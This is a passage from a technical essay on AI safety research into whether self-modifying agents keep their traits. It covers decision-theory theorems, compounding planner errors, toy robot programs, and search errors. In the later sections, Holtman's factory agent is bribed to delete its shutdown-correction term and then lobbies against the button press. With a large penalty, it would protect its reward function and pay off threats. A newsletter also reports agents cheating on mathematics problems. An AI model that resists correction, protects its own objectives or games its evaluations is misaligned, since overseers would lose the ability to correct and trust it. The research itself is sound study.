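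One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy as long as the world is fair, meaning that utility depends only on outward behaviour. Every self-modifying policy has a counterpart that behaves identically without modifying anything, so the two have the same value in a fair world. The robot's original rewards are fair, but deducting 0.005 for each comparison a program makes them unfair, so an agent running the slower of two equivalent programs would have a reason to rewrite itself.

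Demski and colleagues were dissatisfied with this result because a single calculation fixes every choice, so no part of the agent has to trust another. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and is uncertain about its other choices, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, and a message tells it which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability q, the expected payoff is 5q dollars for red and 10(1 − q) dollars for green. It therefore presses red whenever q is above 2/3, even though pressing green both times pays the most.

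A second theorem rules out such problems by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. Together with fairness, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. But the agent's trust then comes from an assumption that its decisions are already good, rather than from reasoning about how it makes them.

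The third theorem includes that reasoning. It needs five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: each modification fixes the agent's response to one other observation, and that response is not itself a modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: forcing a later choice is worth exactly as much as making the same choice freely.
- Faith in joint argmax: leaving the later choice to whichever action belongs to the best pair of choices is worth at least as much as knowing the best pair.
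- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule, though it may not know which action it will take.

The proof compares forcing a later choice with leaving it open:

1. By fairness, forcing the choice is worth the same as making it freely.
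2. That is worth no more than the best pair of a present and a later choice.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent gets at least as much by leaving the later choice to whichever action belongs to the best pair.
4. By coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure, its later self will choose that action anyway, so forcing a choice gains nothing.

This comes closer to the Vingean principle, because the agent trusts its later self without knowing what that self will do. Demski and colleagues still consider faith in joint argmax nearly a violation of the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own expectations, which is hard to do without contradiction. They expect any realistic theorem to keep some limit on self-modification, because an agent that learns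 from experience can never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

In a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, Demski dropped the special class of self-modifying actions. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), any action in that model may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This makes the model more like accidents such as the Mars rover's.

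### Learning to trust on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the requirement that the agent already know how good its later choices will be. The note is unsigned but is probably by Eduard Kapelko, who wrote *Cyclic Ablation* (2025). It appears on the website of a mathematics PhD student called Ed, who lists a paper on cyclic ablation.

In the note's first case, the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by some amount ε. The same proof shows that this error does not grow, so a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. In the second case, the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Its average error then shrinks to zero, under conditions on how well it learns.

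This is not enough, because the agent could still misjudge which action belongs to the best pair. Suppose its present options are A and B, and the value of each depends on a later choice between X and Y:

| Present choice | Later choice X | Later choice Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B whichever later choice the agent makes. But suppose the agent believes that it will choose Y if it chooses A, and X if it chooses B. A then looks worth 0.2 and B looks worth 0.8, so the agent chooses B. The note's main theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent's present choice is no evidence about its later choice, and that one present action is always best.

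An agent can avoid the assumption of independence in two ways. It can restrict itself to policies in which its present choice is the best match for every later choice, but these may not include the best policy overall. Or it can commit to trying every combination infinitely often, though less and less frequently, and so learn all their values. The second way needs no assumptions about the table of values, but an agent that acts only once cannot use it.

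The earlier argument for trust between such agents in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* fails if they explore, because an exploring agent does not always take the action it judges best. The new note makes exploration rare enough to have no effect on the long-run average. But the average can go to zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. If it wrongly prefers a modification at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it has done so only 11 times by round 1,024, or about 1% of the time. One of those modifications could remove the commitment to explore, which Everitt and colleagues noted a realistic agent may want to do. The note excludes such sweeping changes by still assuming that self-modification is limited. It leaves open what happens when a successor has its own separate learning process, as is usual when one program builds another.

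### How small errors compound

A planner with limited computing power may choose well but not perfectly. Tětek and colleagues showed that a fixed tolerance at the start permits a later loss that grows exponentially with time, up to the most any agent can lose. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.55, the permitted loss reaches that maximum of 10 at step 29, and the tolerance guarantees nothing from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance scaled up in proportion, to 5.5, the guarantee lasts until step 290. Heavier discounting therefore ends the guarantee sooner.

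Being nearly optimal from the start is thus not a stable trait. Even before step 29, the limit applies only to the average over what the agent might observe. A planner with a tolerance of 0.55 could accept a successor that loses everything after an observation that has a 5.5% chance of occurring, since the expected loss is 0.055 × 10 = 0.55.

Mistaken beliefs do less damage than imperfect choices. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent that always picks the action it judges best but assigns slightly wrong probabilities to its observations. If no probability is off by more than δ, its loss at any step is at most

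```
2 / (1 − γ)  −  2 / (1 − γ · (1 − δ))
```

With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.3 percentage points, the loss stays below 0.53 however many times the agent modifies itself. The agent avoids any change it believes is harmful, and its beliefs remain nearly correct. An agent that chooses imperfectly lacks this protection, because it may choose to become an agent that chooses worse.

Tětek and colleagues note that telling the agent about its own imperfection might not help, because its reasoning about the imperfection would be subject to the same errors. They suspect that other realistic models of limited rationality would give similar long-run results, but they did not prove this. They also left out any means for people to correct the agent along the way.

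### Evaluating a successor exactly is not trusting it

The robot's planner violates the Vingean principle because it works out in advance everything a successor will do. *Seeking collaborators* raises the same objection to reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let agents look up the result of any computation, including their own. Such oracles allow agents to reason about their equals, but no real agent could have one. Demski and Garrabrant add that theories of this type require an agent to be larger than the world it reasons about, and that such an agent does not usually reason about itself.

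The objection is correct, but the robot's accepted set can still be used to check more abstract tests. Suppose a second planner cannot calculate values and knows only whether each successor works with an empty battery. If it rejects those that do, it accepts CWW, CCW, CWC and CCC. The exact every-state test accepts only the first two, so the abstract rule accepts every good successor but also two that earn nothing when they start with a full battery. If the second planner also knows what each successor does with a full battery, it can match the exact test without calculating values or knowing what the successor does at b = 1.

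A comment on *Seeking collaborators* proposes an experiment of this kind. Researchers would take a program known to play a simple game such as tic-tac-toe optimally and change its code slightly, so that it plays worse but keeps the same objective. They would then test whether the altered program would restore the original if it could modify itself. Once they had solved this for small changes, they would try larger ones. The original and altered programs resemble a boundary pair, except that the worse program does the judging.

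An abstract rule that agrees with the answers in small cases may still fail where nobody can compute them. Extending the rule to those cases needs a separate argument, such as Payor's proof that an agent can accept a successor whose later proofs it has not seen. Demski now works on a version of the problem for learning agents. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research programme MATS, he is studying when a learner that represents human scientific progress should trust one that represents AI progress.

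### A line that moves

The boundary depends on the programming language. If we remove the test b<1 from the robot's grammar, the remaining programs have only four behaviours, WWW, CCC, CCW and WWC, and the every-state test with a tolerance of 0.55 accepts only CCW. Every accepted successor now charges at b = 1, but only because the smaller grammar cannot express an acceptable program that doesn't. With the full grammar, the planner also accepts CWW, which works at b = 1 instead of charging. Someone who studied only the smaller grammar's results might mistake charging at b = 1 for a stable trait that the planner insists on.

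Changing the tolerance also moves the boundary, but some traits survive much larger changes than others. Under the every-state test with the full grammar, they hold for the following ranges:

| Trait shared by every accepted program | Tolerances for which it holds |
|---|---|
| Works at b = 1 | below 0.526 |
| Charges at b = 0 | below 4.737 |
| Works at b = 2 | below 5.737 |

Because the tolerance is a choice, a single accepted set cannot show which of these traits matter, but the range of tolerances over which each trait survives can. The planner easily gives up working at b = 1, while charging an empty battery survives unless the planner tolerates a loss of more than 80% of the optimal value from a full battery. A claim about stability is more informative when it includes such a range, and repeating the search in a richer language is worthwhile to see whether the trait survives there too.

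The environment is harder to vary because there is no end to what it might contain. Holtman's factory agent has a correction term in its reward function that makes it indifferent to when people press the button. Without this term, it would divert effort from building cars to lobbying for a later press. Holtman added a creature, the Bribal Cat, that offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies. A penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the required bribe to about 5,000 cars. But if the penalty were too large, the agent would devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from remote dangers such as meteorites, and would pay off anyone who threatened to change the function, even if the threat was not very credible.

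Holtman concludes that no agent can keep its safety features in every possible world, so any proof must restrict what the world may contain. The fairness assumption of Demski and colleagues is one such restriction, and it excludes the Cat, which pays for a change in the agent's code rather than for anything the agent does. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, builds a similar restriction into the definition of a decision problem, which may depend on what an agent would choose in various situations but not on its source code. Real environments do not always meet this restriction, since people often pay for changes to software, and a company might well offer an agent's owner money to remove a safeguard. A claim that a trait is stable should therefore state the class of environments it covers, and the search should include several members of that class.

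### From tiny programs to large ones

A three-symbol program is much smaller than a large AI system, and it also has no model of the world, no goals it could reconsider and no parts that could work against one another. In the discussion of *Seeking collaborators*, Demski warns that when nobody understands the algorithm a system has learned, it is hard to rule out inner agents with their own views on self-improvement. The robot's grammar cannot produce such an agent. The traits are also much simpler. Anyone can check whether a program charges at b = 0, but there is no comparable test for honesty in a large system.

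Small examples are enough to refute general claims. The satisficer's 24 agents disprove the claim that a trait persists whenever every accepted successor has it, and no fact about larger agents can change that. The hedonistic agent likewise shows that stability does not imply safety. Small examples are much weaker evidence that a general claim is true. Even if every accepted program up to size 7 has a trait, a program of size 9 may lack it, or a larger program may have abilities that make the trait irrelevant.

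It is natural to treat a positive pattern as a conjecture. The robot's rule, to charge when empty and never when full, suggests a statement about batteries of any size that someone could try to prove. The part about never charging when full extends easily, since a robot that charges when full never leaves that state and earns nothing. The rest may not extend, because whether it is acceptable to charge at a middle level depends on how often the robot returns there, which has to be recalculated for a larger battery. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues and of Demski and colleagues do not depend on program size, but they apply only to agents that satisfy their assumptions, and a survey of small programs provides no evidence that a large one does.

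### Searching for errors in the test

If the planner's test makes mistakes, a thorough search will find them. Suppose the planner estimates each program's shortfall with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. A program as bad as WWW, with a true shortfall of 4.737, passes a tolerance of 0.55 if the planner underestimates its shortfall by at least 4.187, which has a probability of about 1 in 70,000. Even at that rate, in a space with a million such programs and ten optimal ones, the planner would accept about 14 bad programs and seven good ones, so about two thirds of the accepted set would be bad.

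The problem gets worse if the search learns where the errors are. Holtman warns that an agent with an imperfect world model has an incentive to exploit the places where the model predicts poorly, unless the agent assigns less value to uncertain outcomes. A search guided by the planner's scores would likewise move towards programs that the planner overrates. Agents can also find loopholes for themselves. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported in September that Google DeepMind had set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems and that some began to cheat.

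An exact planner makes no calculation errors, but its model of the world may be wrong, and its score may leave something out. In the earlier example of an agent with ten tasks, every verdict was correct by the measured score, yet the agent kept getting worse.

A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the space with a million bad programs and ten good ones, requiring both tests would reduce the expected number of bad acceptances from 14 to about 0.0002, while still accepting about five of the good programs. However, a second test by a planner with the same model of the world could add almost nothing, because both planners would share the model's mistakes. Unlike a search that stops at its first success, enumeration records how many candidates the planner has judged, which makes it possible to estimate how many acceptances are mistakes or to divide an error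 budget among the verdicts.

Boundary pairs are especially vulnerable to estimation error because they can include programs that barely pass. With a tolerance of 0.55, CCW passes the every-state test by only 0.024, so slightly overestimating its shortfall would make it fail. CWW passes by the full 0.55, and WCW fails by 4.187. The pair CCW / WCW is therefore weaker evidence about where the boundary lies than CWW / WWW, although a list of accepted and rejected programs would not show this difference.
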